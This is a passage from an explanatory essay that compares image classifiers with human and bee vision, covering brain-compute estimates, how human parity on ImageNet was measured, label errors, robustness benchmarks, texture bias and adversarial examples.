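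He also compared power use, estimating that the primary visual cortex runs on 0.18 watts and that CoAtNet-7 would need 13 watts to process ten images a second on efficient hardware. The 2014 comparison with monkeys found a larger gap. The macaque's object-recognition pathway ran on about half a watt and used about 400 times less energy than a network on a graphics card. These gaps reflect differences in hardware as much as in the amount of computing, so they don't show how many operations the cortex performs.

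For a second estimate, Zarncke spread CoAtNet-7's 2 × 10²³ training FLOPs over 18 years of life and scaled the result up to the brain. He reported 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but his inputs give about 10¹⁷.

Zarncke came to distrust the result while collecting the data, and he considered not publishing the post. The eye has 120 million rods, while CoAtNet-7 took in about a quarter of a million pixels. The visual system also combines blurred fragments from successive eye movements into a stable picture, builds something like a three-dimensional model of the scene, and works out what is moving and what people in view are doing. Programs existed for some of these tasks, but he judged that none came close to human performance. He concluded that he had been wrong to assume that an algorithm already covered one region of the brain.

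### A test on bees

Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, tested a related claim about bees. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, had argued in a 2020 draft report that computer vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks and used about as much computing. Bees suit this comparison because researchers have trained them to classify pictures and their brains are small, with only about a million neurons.

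The bee data came from an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A bee flew into a maze and saw a sample picture, then chose among four others by landing on a tube beside one of them. The correct tube led to sugar water. Over three days, the bees learned to pick the picture identical to the sample. The experimenters then gave them new pictures from the same four categories (star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes), and the bees had to pick the one in the same category as the sample. They chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Their eyesight may have lowered their score, since Shor estimated that each picture covered only about 20 by 20 points of a bee's vision.

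For comparison, Shor chose a small network by Lee and colleagues that classifies 32 by 32 pixel pictures into five categories after seeing one example of each. It was right 72.8% of the time. Shor estimated that the bees' 60% accuracy with four options would be about 55% with five, so the network did somewhat better, though the bees' pictures may have been harder.

The two sides of the computing estimate were:

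- **Bee:** Shor took a million neurons and a billion synapses and applied Carlsmith's estimates of the computing each one needs, which gave about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. About a third of the bee's brain handles vision and learning, leaving 4 × 10⁹. At a guess of five seconds per choice, that is 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per picture.
- **Network:** Shor scaled down the count for ResNet-18, a similar network, by depth and picture size and got 2 × 10⁷ FLOPs per picture.

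By these figures, the bee uses about a thousand times as much computing as the network. Shor thought this broadly supported Cotra's claim, because Carlsmith's estimates for the brain could be about a hundred times too high or too low and several features of the comparison favoured the network.

Both figures are rough. ResNet-18's count appears to be in multiply-adds, in which case its FLOPs would be twice that number. Scaling by depth also ignores how many filters each layer has, and doubling the filters would roughly quadruple the work. Shor acknowledged that counting the network's layers directly would be more accurate.

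The assumption of five seconds matters more. Moravec, Carlsmith and Zarncke all assumed that people process ten images a second. Allowing the bee the same tenth of a second per picture cuts its computing to 4 × 10⁸ FLOPs, about 20 times the network's. If each of the bee's neurons also does the equivalent of 1,000 instructions per second, as in Moravec's 1998 estimate for the human brain, the figure falls to about 3 × 10⁷, close to the network's. Nobody timed how long the bees took to decide, so the experiment can't show whether the gap is a thousandfold or doesn't exist.

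Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, responded to the post with an objection that also applies to the human comparison. The network had trained for one task, while a bee also uses its eyes to detect movement and judge depth. He added that a bee might know the right answer and fly elsewhere, which would lower its score for reasons unrelated to its vision. He guessed that accounting for these differences would reduce Shor's gap by a factor of about 50, from a thousandfold to twentyfold. Another reader suggested that standard techniques could cut the network's computing by a factor of ten or more with little loss of accuracy, which would widen the gap again.

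## How human parity on ImageNet was measured

The human error rate of 5.1%, which classifiers had to beat in 2015 to claim human parity, is the score of one person, Andrej Karpathy. He worked in the Stanford laboratory that organised the contest and did the classification task in 2014. Karpathy (2014) describes this in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, a post on his website. He also contributed the part on human accuracy to the paper by Russakovsky and colleagues, which gives the full results.

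A person can misclassify these images even though people approved the labels. Karpathy's explanation is that the Mechanical Turk workers answered an easier question. A worker asked only whether a picture showed a Border terrier could say yes without knowing that the list also contained Norfolk and Norwich terriers, whereas an entrant has to choose among all 1,000 categories.

### One annotator and 1,500 images

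Karpathy built a web page that showed a test photograph beside the list of categories. Each category had 13 example pictures from the training set, and similar categories were next to each other. The user could scroll through the list or search it by name before clicking on five categories.

He considered hiring Mechanical Turk workers, and then undergraduates, before holding a labelling session for the experts in his own laboratory. He also used predictions from GoogLeNet, the Google network that won the 2014 contest, to shorten the list of categories to about 100. People still overlooked categories, and their error rates reached 13% to 15%.

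Andrej Karpathy practised on 500 validation images and then labelled 1,500 randomly chosen test images. He labelled about one a minute, though images of dogs, birds or monkeys could take several minutes. A second expert did the same with fewer images.

| | Karpathy | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images | 500 | 100 |
| Test images | 1,500 | 258 |
| Top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's top-5 error on the same images | 6.8% | 5.8% |

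GoogLeNet's figures are for its contest entry, which averaged many passes over each image.

Karpathy misclassified 76 images and GoogLeNet 102. Both got 30 of the same images wrong, so Karpathy alone missed 46 and GoogLeNet alone missed 72. Russakovsky and colleagues compared the two error rates as if they came from separate samples and found a one-sided p-value of 0.022. If the two were equally good, chance would give Karpathy a lead at least this large about once in 45 tries. Because both classified the same images, a test that uses only the 118 images on which they differed fits better, and it gives a p-value of about 0.01. Karpathy was very probably better than GoogLeNet at this task.

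The second annotator did much worse than GoogLeNet, and nearly half of their errors came from never considering the right category. Russakovsky and colleagues also took the 204 images that both people had labelled and counted an image as correct if either person got it right. The resulting "optimistic" human error was 2.4%, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet. But pooling two people's answers allows up to ten guesses per image, so the comparison favours the humans.

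### What people got wrong

Russakovsky and colleagues sorted the mistakes on the 1,500 images by cause. Some mistakes fit none of the main categories, so the columns don't add up to the totals.

| Cause of the mistake | Karpathy | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing similar categories, such as dog breeds | 28 | 7 |
| Not realising that the category was on the list | 18 | none |
| Several listed objects in one picture | 12 | 24 |
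| Too few example pictures to learn the category | 4 | none |
| Very small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photograph altered with a filter | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other abstract version | 0 | 6 |

Karpathy made most of his errors because he didn't know ImageNet's categories well enough. For example, he could see that an image showed a dog but couldn't name the breed. GoogLeNet more often failed to recognise things that any person would, such as an ant on a flower stem or a quill in someone's hand.

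Practice could prevent many of the human errors. Karpathy's error would have been 3.2% without his 28 confusions between similar categories, and 2.0% if he had also avoided the 18 errors he made by overlooking the correct category. In a note he added in February 2015, he estimated that a group of very dedicated expert labellers might reach 3%, with about 2% as an optimistic lower limit. GoogLeNet's error would fall only from 6.8% to 6.3% if it never confused similar categories.

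### What a five-guess test with 120 dog breeds rewards

The contest's categories favour a system trained on many labelled pictures. A network trains on about 1,300 pictures of each of the 120 dog breeds, or roughly 150,000 photographs of dogs. Karpathy had 13 examples of each breed on his screen and what he remembered from practice.

The five-guess rule, which lets an entrant name several similar terriers, also helps the network. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* that the list of categories contains exactly five turtles, so a program that names all five is never wrong about a turtle. A person could do the same but would first have to find all five on the list, whereas the network scores every category for every image.

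A low top-5 error shows that a system can narrow a picture down to a few similar categories, but it is weak evidence that the system would recognise a common object in an awkward photograph.

### The claims of 2015

In early 2015, several groups reported lower error rates than Karpathy's. Kaiming He and colleagues reported 4.94% in "Delving Deep into Rectifiers: Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification" and said that, to their knowledge, it was the first published result to surpass people on this test. A Google group reported 4.8% a few days later.

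The paper's text was more cautious than its title. Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general. Programs still made obvious mistakes on everyday objects, they said, such as those in Pascal VOC, an older contest with 20 common categories. Their own network made no errors in 113 of the ImageNet categories, but it missed 49% of the letter openers, 38% of the spotlights and 36% of the restaurants. They thought it had particular trouble with images that require an understanding of context.

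The statistics don't support the claim of surpassing people either. Karpathy labelled a sample of 1,500 images, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n images is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500) = 0.0057

or 0.57 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 4.0% to 6.2%. The network's score comes from 100,000 images, so its own margin is only about 0.13 points. The 4.94% is well inside Karpathy's interval, as is Google's 4.8%, so neither result demonstrated a win over him. To distinguish 5.1% from 4.94%, a person would need to label about 70,000 images, which would take some 1,200 hours at Karpathy's pace.

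ResNet's contest entry of December 2015 had an error of 3.57%. This is below the interval for Karpathy's error, so the entry beat him by more than chance would explain. A single ResNet-152 model run at five image sizes had an error of 4.49%, which is inside the interval.

The interval accounts only for chance in which images Karpathy drew. It doesn't cover differences between people or in how hard they tried, which are much larger. In a February 2015 note, Karpathy wrote, "Human accuracy is not a point. It lives on a tradeoff curve." His own error rate was 5.1%, while colleagues with almost no training and less patience had error rates of up to 15%. He estimated that a dedicated group could reach 3%, lower than even ResNet's contest entry.

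The year 2015 nevertheless became the usual date. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range* (2020) dates superhuman performance to that year, citing the 4.49% error of a single ResNet-152. It also gives a rough idea of how untrained people score. Five volunteers tried Karpathy's interface and got between 74% and 89% of the images right, with a median of 81%. They were not a random sample and worked for as long as their patience lasted. Measured against their median error of 19%, machines passed untrained people in 2012, when AlexNet's contest entry had an error of 15.3%.

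The computing needed for "human-level" accuracy also depends on which person sets the standard. For each standard, the next table shows which of the network set-ups with known operation counts meets it with the fewest operations. The last column compares that count, at ten images a second, with the 1998 figure of 10¹³ operations per second.

| Standard | Network and test | Top-5 error | FLOPs per image | Share of the 1998 budget |
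|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second annotator, 12.0% | GoogLeNet, one crop | 10.1% | 3.2 billion | 1/300 |
| Karpathy, 5.1% | ResNet-101, five sizes | 4.60% | 540 billion | 1/2 |
| Below Karpathy's interval, 4.0% | ResNet contest entry | 3.57% | 2.7 to 3.8 trillion | 3 |

The close match between ResNet-101 and Moravec's budget therefore depends on treating Karpathy's score as exact and typical of people. Using a less practised annotator as the benchmark would cut the computation needed for human parity by a factor of about 170, and requiring clear statistical evidence would raise it by a factor of five to seven.

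### Checking the labels

All these scores count an answer as wrong if it differs from the contest's label, even when the answer is reasonable. To test how often this happens, Pierre Stock and Moustapha Cisse of Facebook's AI laboratory took every validation image that a network had got wrong and showed it to five Mechanical Turk workers together with the network's answer (*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, 2017). They counted the answer as correct if at least four of the five workers said it was relevant to the image.

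For ResNet-101, run on one central crop, this check cut the top-1 error from 22.69% to 9.47%. A similar check of its five guesses cut the top-5 error from 6.44% to 1.94%. All five workers agreed with ResNet-101's answer in about 40% of the images it had apparently misclassified. Many of these images contained several objects, or one that fitted two categories, such as an airliner with a visible wing. Stock and Cisse concluded that ImageNet was "(almost) solved" for top-5 accuracy.

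Their procedure was lenient. The workers reviewed only the answers that the contest had marked wrong, so the check could lower the error rate but never raise it. They also answered the same kind of yes-or-no question that had produced the original labels, and a worker who can't tell two breeds apart may accept either. The 1.94% isn't comparable with Karpathy's 5.1%, because nobody reviewed his rejected answers in the same way.

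In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Lucas Beyer and colleagues relabelled the validation images. Their design appears in a later Google study, *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022). Beyer's group collected possible labels from 19 models. Five experts labelled 256 images, which the group used to choose the six models whose predictions were the most precise while still finding more than 97% of the correct labels. Crowd workers then reviewed the six models' predictions to produce the new labels, which allow several per image. Recent gains in accuracy were smaller on these labels than on the old ones, so part of the apparent progress came from models learning the quirks of ImageNet's original labelling.

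Estimates of how many original labels are plainly wrong vary. Karpathy and his co-authors found 0.3% in their 1,500 images. Vasudevan and colleagues cite two higher figures: at least 4% of the bird pictures, according to experts from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, and 5.83% of ImageNet, from a study in which crowd workers checked labels that an algorithm had flagged. The bird figure is probably higher than Karpathy's partly because ornithologists can spot mistakes that he couldn't. If 5.83% is close to correct, wrong labels could largely explain the difference between a 5.1% error rate and a 3.57% one.

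Vasudevan and colleagues also found that 797 validation images, or 1.6% of the set, appear in the training set as exact copies but with a different label in every case. In a subset they checked, two-thirds of the training labels were also correct, so often both labels fitted the image.

### Five trained people in 2020

To deal with both problems, Shankar and colleagues allowed one guess instead of five and counted it as correct if it matched any valid label for the image.

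Measuring parity first required a list of valid labels for each image. Three of the researchers spent three months reviewing the top predictions of 72 models on about 40,000 images, half of them from the original validation set, and made 182,597 judgements. Among the validation images, 18.2% had more than one correct label. Scored against the new labels, the models typically did 8.9 percentage points better than on top-1 accuracy, which counts some correct answers as wrong, and 7.4 points worse than on top-5 accuracy, which allows five guesses.

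Five of the study's authors, labelled A to E, then took the test. They practised on 3,000 images and had 100 example pictures per category instead of Karpathy's 13. They also wrote a 400-page guide to telling similar categories apart and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience. A, B and C had seen the test images during the review, so they waited six months before starting, while D and E had never seen them. The table gives the accuracy on 1,000 images from the original validation set, one for each category.

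| | All images | Without dogs | Objects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 84.9% | 82.5% |
| Best model of 2020 | 95.5% | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| Labeller A | 91.9% | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| Labeller B | 94.7% | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| Labeller C | 96.2% | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| Labeller D | 95.7% | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| Labeller E | 97.3% | 98.7% | 98.8% |

ResNet-50, a single network with a 2015 design, made almost twice as many mistakes as the worst of the five people and nearly six times as many as the best. Shankar and colleagues reported that all five people scored 3 to 9 percentage points above the performance levels of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared.

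The 2020 results show that the 2015 networks owed their lead partly to the five guesses. They don't contradict the old top-5 scores, since the people in 2020 had more practice than Karpathy and took a different test. Matching trained people under the new rules took a model trained on a billion Instagram photographs, and even that model scored below the best of them, labeller E. The p-value for that difference is 0.037, which somewhat overstates the evidence because E was the best of five.

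Many of the remaining human errors were on images of dogs. All five people misclassified the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models misclassified the same 27 images, 19 of which showed objects, including a cup and a nail. On the 590 object categories, even labeller A, who came last overall, beat the best model. People don't need special training to recognise a cup, so these categories are the fairest test of human vision in the set. The models also trailed people most on these categories.

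### Overtaking the best person

By 2022 the overall result had changed. Vasudevan and colleagues examined ViT-3B, a network with three billion weights and an initial multi-label accuracy of 96.3% on 20,000 validation images. A panel of five researchers reviewed each of its 676 apparent mistakes and decided that 298 were correct answers, unclear cases or errors in the original label. In one borderline case, the label was "dough" and the model answered "bagel".

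They then compared the model and a second one, Greedy Soups, with labeller E on the 1,000 images from 2020. They rescored E's old answers against the updated labels, which raised E's accuracy by 0.1 points.

| | All images | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Labeller E | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

Overall, both models beat the best person, E, but neither did so on objects. Greedy Soups led overall by only 12 images in 1,000 and ViT-3B by four, while E led Greedy Soups on objects by about one image. Greedy Soups' overall lead is borderline statistically significant if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples. The panel also focused on the models' mistakes rather than E's, which may have given the models a slight advantage.

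ViT-3B and people still made different kinds of mistakes. The panel rated about 40% of the model's remaining errors as major, meaning that the answer would be obviously wrong to a person who understood the categories. In one such error, the model classified pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle.

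## Where the classifiers failed and people did not

Almost all the scores so far come from ImageNet's own photographs. People also recognise things in fog, at odd angles and in unlikely places, and Moravec's estimate for vision has to cover that too. From 2013 onwards, researchers tested AlexNet, VGG and ResNet on such pictures. The networks failed on many that people found easy, though later models did better.

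The cause of a failure matters for the comparison with Moravec's estimate. If a network fails because it is too small, its operation count understates the computing that human-like recognition needs. If it fails because of its training pictures, the same number of operations with different weights might be enough.

### New photographs of the same kind

In the mildest test, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) repeated the procedure that had produced the original validation images, with no deliberate changes. They searched Flickr for photographs uploaded in roughly the same years, showed them to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48 with the original instructions, and chose 10,000. They used this new set, ImageNetV2, to test networks trained on the original ImageNet. The table gives top-1 accuracy.

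| Network | Old images | New images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19, with a later step that rescales each layer's outputs | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| Best network tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Chance can't explain a drop of this size, because with 10,000 images the margin of error is at most one point either way. Another suspect was overfitting to the test. Researchers had spent years choosing designs that scored well on the same 50,000 validation images, so the scores might have reflected those images and little else. In that case the later networks, which came out of more rounds of tuning, should have lost the most. They lost the least. The accuracies lie close to a straight line,

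new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

with both in percent, so each point that a network gained on the old images was worth slightly more than a point on the new ones. The ranking hardly changed either, and ResNet-152 was 21st on both sets. This is the best reply to anyone who reads the drop as proof that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet was an illusion. Recht and his co-authors add that they can't exclude a milder kind of overfitting that costs every network about the same amount.

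Recht's group assembled three test sets from the same pool of photographs and removed wrongly labelled images by hand. Each image had a selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its category. The old validation images averaged 0.71. The group concluded that the new images were probably a little harder, and found that small choices in collecting them had large effects.

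| How the group chose ten images per category | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy | Change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| To match the frequencies of the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
| Any image with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
| The ten with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

Top-5 accuracy varied by ten percentage points depending on how readily workers agreed about the pictures. By comparison, Karpathy's error rate was 5.1%, and the first claim to have beaten him was based on a lead of 0.16 points.

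Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why the points fall on a line. Give each image a difficulty τ and each network a skill s, and let the probability of a right answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy on that set is

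Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

A new test set changes μ and σ in the same way for every network. Applying the inverse of Φ to a network's old and new accuracies gives two values that are both linear in s, so plotting one against the other for all the networks gives a straight line. Recht's group treat the model as an illustration and don't claim it is the true explanation.

On this model a harder test set lowers everybody's score, but the evidence is that people's scores don't drop. If they did, the classifiers' drop would be little evidence about human parity. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories that the group had also rebuilt, people did about equally well on the old images and on the new images that the networks most often got wrong. On ImageNet, the five trained labellers of Shankar and colleagues scored about the same on the old and new tests in 2020.

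It is unclear why the new photographs are harder for a network. Recht and colleagues suggest small objects, colour filters and unusual poses, but did not test any of them.

### Unusual poses and backgrounds

*Strike (with) a Pose*, a 2018 paper, turned familiar objects to strange angles in three-dimensional space until classifiers got them wrong. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, treats this test as a borderline case between an attack and an ordinary distribution shift. The search uses the network's own weights to find a bad pose, as an attacker would, but the pose can change a lot, and a real object could end up in it. The search can prove that such poses exist, but it doesn't measure how often they would appear in photographs.

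*ObjectNet*, by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, describes a test set of 50,000 photographs of household objects in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. Mechanical Turk workers took the photographs with a phone app, using random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The licence forbids training on them. Recognition networks, including AlexNet and VGG-19, scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. In a pilot study, people named about 95% of the objects.

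Barbu and colleagues suggest that the classifiers failed because earlier image collections lacked controls. If most photographs of a kind of object show it the right way up in its usual surroundings, a network can learn the surroundings and the angle along with the object, and still score well on a test made of similar photographs. Randomising the background, rotation and viewpoint removes those cues.

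Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the test required networks both to recognize an object and to guess which object in the picture was the labelled one. An ImageNet photograph often shows a single object close up, while many ObjectNet pictures show a cluttered room. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs from the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, and ran AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and three other networks on the boxes alone. With his own code, accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on the full photographs. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. The gain was 10 to 15 points when measured against the scores that Barbu's group had published. He estimated that even if boxes added 30 points to the published scores, a gap of at least 15 points would remain between ObjectNet and ImageNet. *Contemplating real-world object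 classification* (2021) reanalysed the same data and also found that ObjectNet was still hard for the networks.

So clutter accounts for part of the drop, perhaps as much as two-thirds on the most generous assumption. But hand-drawn boxes narrow the gap in accuracy by leaving out work that Moravec's estimate has to cover. People find the object themselves by moving their eyes, and a network that locates objects can need hundreds of times the arithmetic of one that only names them, as the comparison of EfficientDet-D7 with EfficientNet-B2 showed.

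Borji also doubted the figure for human performance. People in the pilot study said which objects they could see in a whole scene, which is easier than giving the one right label to an isolated object. While drawing his boxes, he found a tennis racket that is extremely hard for a person to make out, a pet food container recognisable only by its printed label, and some mislabelled pictures.

This is one case of a more general argument by the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone, which *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarises. He distinguishes performance, the score on a task, from competence, the ability underneath it. People and machines usually take a test under different conditions, so a gap in scores may come from the conditions. These can make either side look better than it is. The pilot study probably did this for people, and the contest's 1,000 fine-grained categories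 did it for the networks of 2015.

### Noise, blur and snow

The most careful attempt to make the conditions equal came from a group centred on Tübingen. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 on pictures that they had degraded in twelve ways. Their design deals with several of the differences that Firestone had in mind:

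- Everybody chose among 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, because people say "dog" and not the name of a breed. For the networks, the group added up the scores of all the ImageNet categories that belong to each of the 16.
- People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, about as long as one glance.
- A noise pattern then covered the screen for another 200 milliseconds, to limit processing in which later brain areas send signals back to earlier ones. The networks only pass signals forward.

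Five or six people took part in most of the laboratory experiments, and participants made 82,880 choices in all. The time limit and the noise pattern can only have lowered the human scores.

People and networks did about equally well when the group removed the colour or swapped it. People were slightly better on low-contrast pictures and on two changes to the picture's frequency content. They were much better on random noise, blur, pictures reduced to fine detail, rotated pictures and three kinds of local scrambling. People also kept spreading their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories as the pictures got worse, while ResNet-152 called almost everything with strong noise a bottle.

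The researchers then trained new networks on the damaged pictures, using the ResNet-50 design with 16 outputs. Each network beat the human observers by a large margin on the kind of damage it had trained on. A network of this size can therefore learn to cope with noise, so the standard ResNet didn't fail simply because it did too little computation.

Training on one kind of noise didn't prepare the networks for another, though. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look much alike to a person, but a network trained on either one scored close to the 6.25% expected from guessing on the other. Networks trained on eight kinds of image, with one of these two noises left out, scored 11% to 14% on the missing noise, while a network trained on that noise scored more than 70%. Geirhos and his co-authors point out that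 nobody can train a network on every possible distortion, and that the people in their laboratory had not seen most of these distortions before.

That leaves open how the weakness changed from one network to the next, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set out to measure. Their test, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of damage, including fog, frost, motion blur and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images at five strengths each. For one kind of damage c, the corruption error of a network is

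CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

where E₁ to E₅ are its top-1 errors at the five strengths and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The average over the 15 kinds is the mean corruption error, which by definition is 100% for AlexNet.

| Network | Top-1 error on undamaged images | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% |
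| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% |

By this measure the networks improved steadily. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative version, which subtracts each network's error on undamaged images to measure how much error the damage adds. ResNet-50 scores 105% on that, slightly worse than AlexNet. The two scores imply that top-1 error on damaged pictures averaged roughly 77% for AlexNet and 59% for ResNet-50. The damage added about 33 points to AlexNet's error and about 35 to ResNet-50's.

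Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the supposedly superhuman classifiers were "decidedly subhuman". They did not test people themselves, and their conclusion relies on laboratory work like that of Geirhos and colleagues, which used 16 categories instead of 1,000. The relative score also puts more accurate networks at a disadvantage, because a network that makes fewer errors on undamaged pictures has more correct answers to lose. On damaged pictures, ResNet-50 still made nearly a quarter fewer mistakes than AlexNet.

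Smaller disturbances also changed the networks' predictions. As a picture gradually grew or shrank, ResNet-18's top prediction changed from one frame to the next 15.6% of the time.

Size did help in ResNeXt, a successor of ResNet. Replacing ResNeXt-50 with the much larger ResNeXt-101 lowered the error on undamaged images only from 22.9% to 21.0%, but lowered the relative score from 88.6% to 80.1%. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that extra capacity and redundancy make a network more stable when the input is poor. The result is the clearest sign in these experiments that some of the missing robustness requires more arithmetic, and it gives a little support to Carlsmith's guess that matching people fully would take many times as much computing as a small classifier uses.

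*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes critics who think that ImageNet-C understates robustness in many applications, because the network is given no information about each kind of damage and no chance to adjust to it, even when the same damage recurs. A camera in fog, for example, takes thousands of foggy pictures in a row. People adjust because the retina adapts to the light within a scene, so a network with fixed weights may be at a disadvantage that a small change in procedure could remove. The objection is weaker against the laboratory experiments, where people had 200 milliseconds per picture.

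### A cat with the skin of an elephant

The same laboratory proposed a reason why noise does so much harm. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) suspected that convolutional networks relied mostly on texture, meaning small repeating patterns such as fur and skin. The usual account was that the networks assemble edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

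To find out, they made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant while keeping its outline. ResNet-50's top answer for that picture was Indian elephant, at 63.9%, and no kind of cat was among its top three. The group made 1,280 such pictures, using only photographs and textures that all four of their networks classified correctly. Ten people each saw all of the pictures briefly and chose among the same 16 categories. They were told there was no right or wrong answer. The table includes only answers that matched the shape or the texture.

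| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

In a simpler test that supported this finding, the networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings. These pictures look very different from the training photographs, so the unfamiliar style could have caused the poor results, which is why the group built the mixed pictures.

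Strictly, choosing the elephant isn't a mistake, because the picture contains evidence for both animals. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) warn that researchers easily misread results by treating human vision as the reference point. The texture result is best read as a difference in how classifiers and people recognize objects. Relying on texture becomes a weakness when something such as noise or snow destroys the texture but leaves the shape.

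Geirhos and his co-authors propose that texture is enough to do well on ImageNet, so training never pushes a network to learn much else. They support this with BagNets, which are built like ResNet-50 except that each unit depends on a patch of at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, out of a picture 224 pixels wide. Top-5 accuracy is 70.0% with 9-pixel patches, 80.3% with 17 and 86.4% with 33. AlexNet's top-5 accuracy with one crop is 80.2%, so a network can match it without recognising any shape wider than 17 pixels.

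To test whether the training data were to blame, the group repainted the whole ImageNet training set, giving each photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting so that texture no longer gave away the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time instead of 22%. This network had first been trained on ordinary photographs. With no further training on them after the repainted ones, it still got 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ordinary photographs, while the ordinary ResNet-50 got 16.4% on the repainted ones. It also handled most kinds of distortion better than the ordinary network, often as well as people, but did worse on blurred pictures. Training on both sets together reduced the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 69.3%.

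All these versions of ResNet-50 perform the same 7.7 billion FLOPs per image, so much of the texture bias and some of the fragility went away without a larger network or more inference compute. Some texture bias remains, since 81% is still well short of the human 95.9%.

### Changes too small to see

The strangest failures came to light first. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture that makes a network give a wrong answer. For a picture x with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l, they searched for the change r that

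minimises ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

where f is the classifier and ‖r‖ is the size of the change over all the pixels together. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximate search that trades the size of r against the network's error, and that needs access to the network's weights.

The method worked on every picture Szegedy and colleagues tried. In the best-known examples, AlexNet classified varied photographs correctly, then labelled all of them "ostrich" once they were altered. The average change over 64 pictures was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps between black and white. The researchers judged by eye that the altered pictures were very hard to tell from the originals, but did not formally test this on people.

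Random changes fool the networks far less than deliberate ones. The researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified half of them correctly. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large fooled the networks every time. Some of the altered digits also fooled other networks. When the researchers enlarged the changes somewhat, 43% of the digits altered for one network fooled a second network trained on entirely different examples, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

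Szegedy's group offered two partial explanations. They suggested that the misleading pictures form tiny pockets that random samples almost never land in, but that are so numerous that every ordinary picture has one nearby, much as there is a rational number close to any point on a line. They also calculated upper bounds on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers can magnify a change in its input. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 800,000, not counting the steps between layers. A tiny change could therefore grow enormously as it passes through the network, but the bounds don't show that it does.

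*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that people had often interpreted the results as a flaw of deep networks, although simple linear classifiers have the same problem. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. A linear classifier multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the products. If all the weights have size w and someone shifts each input by ε in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by nεw. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and typically change the total by only √n × εw. The deliberate shifts therefore have √n times the effect, which is a factor of 388 for the 150,528 numbers in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. To match deliberate shifts of 0.0065, random shifts would have to be about 2.5, on a scale that only runs from 0 to 1.

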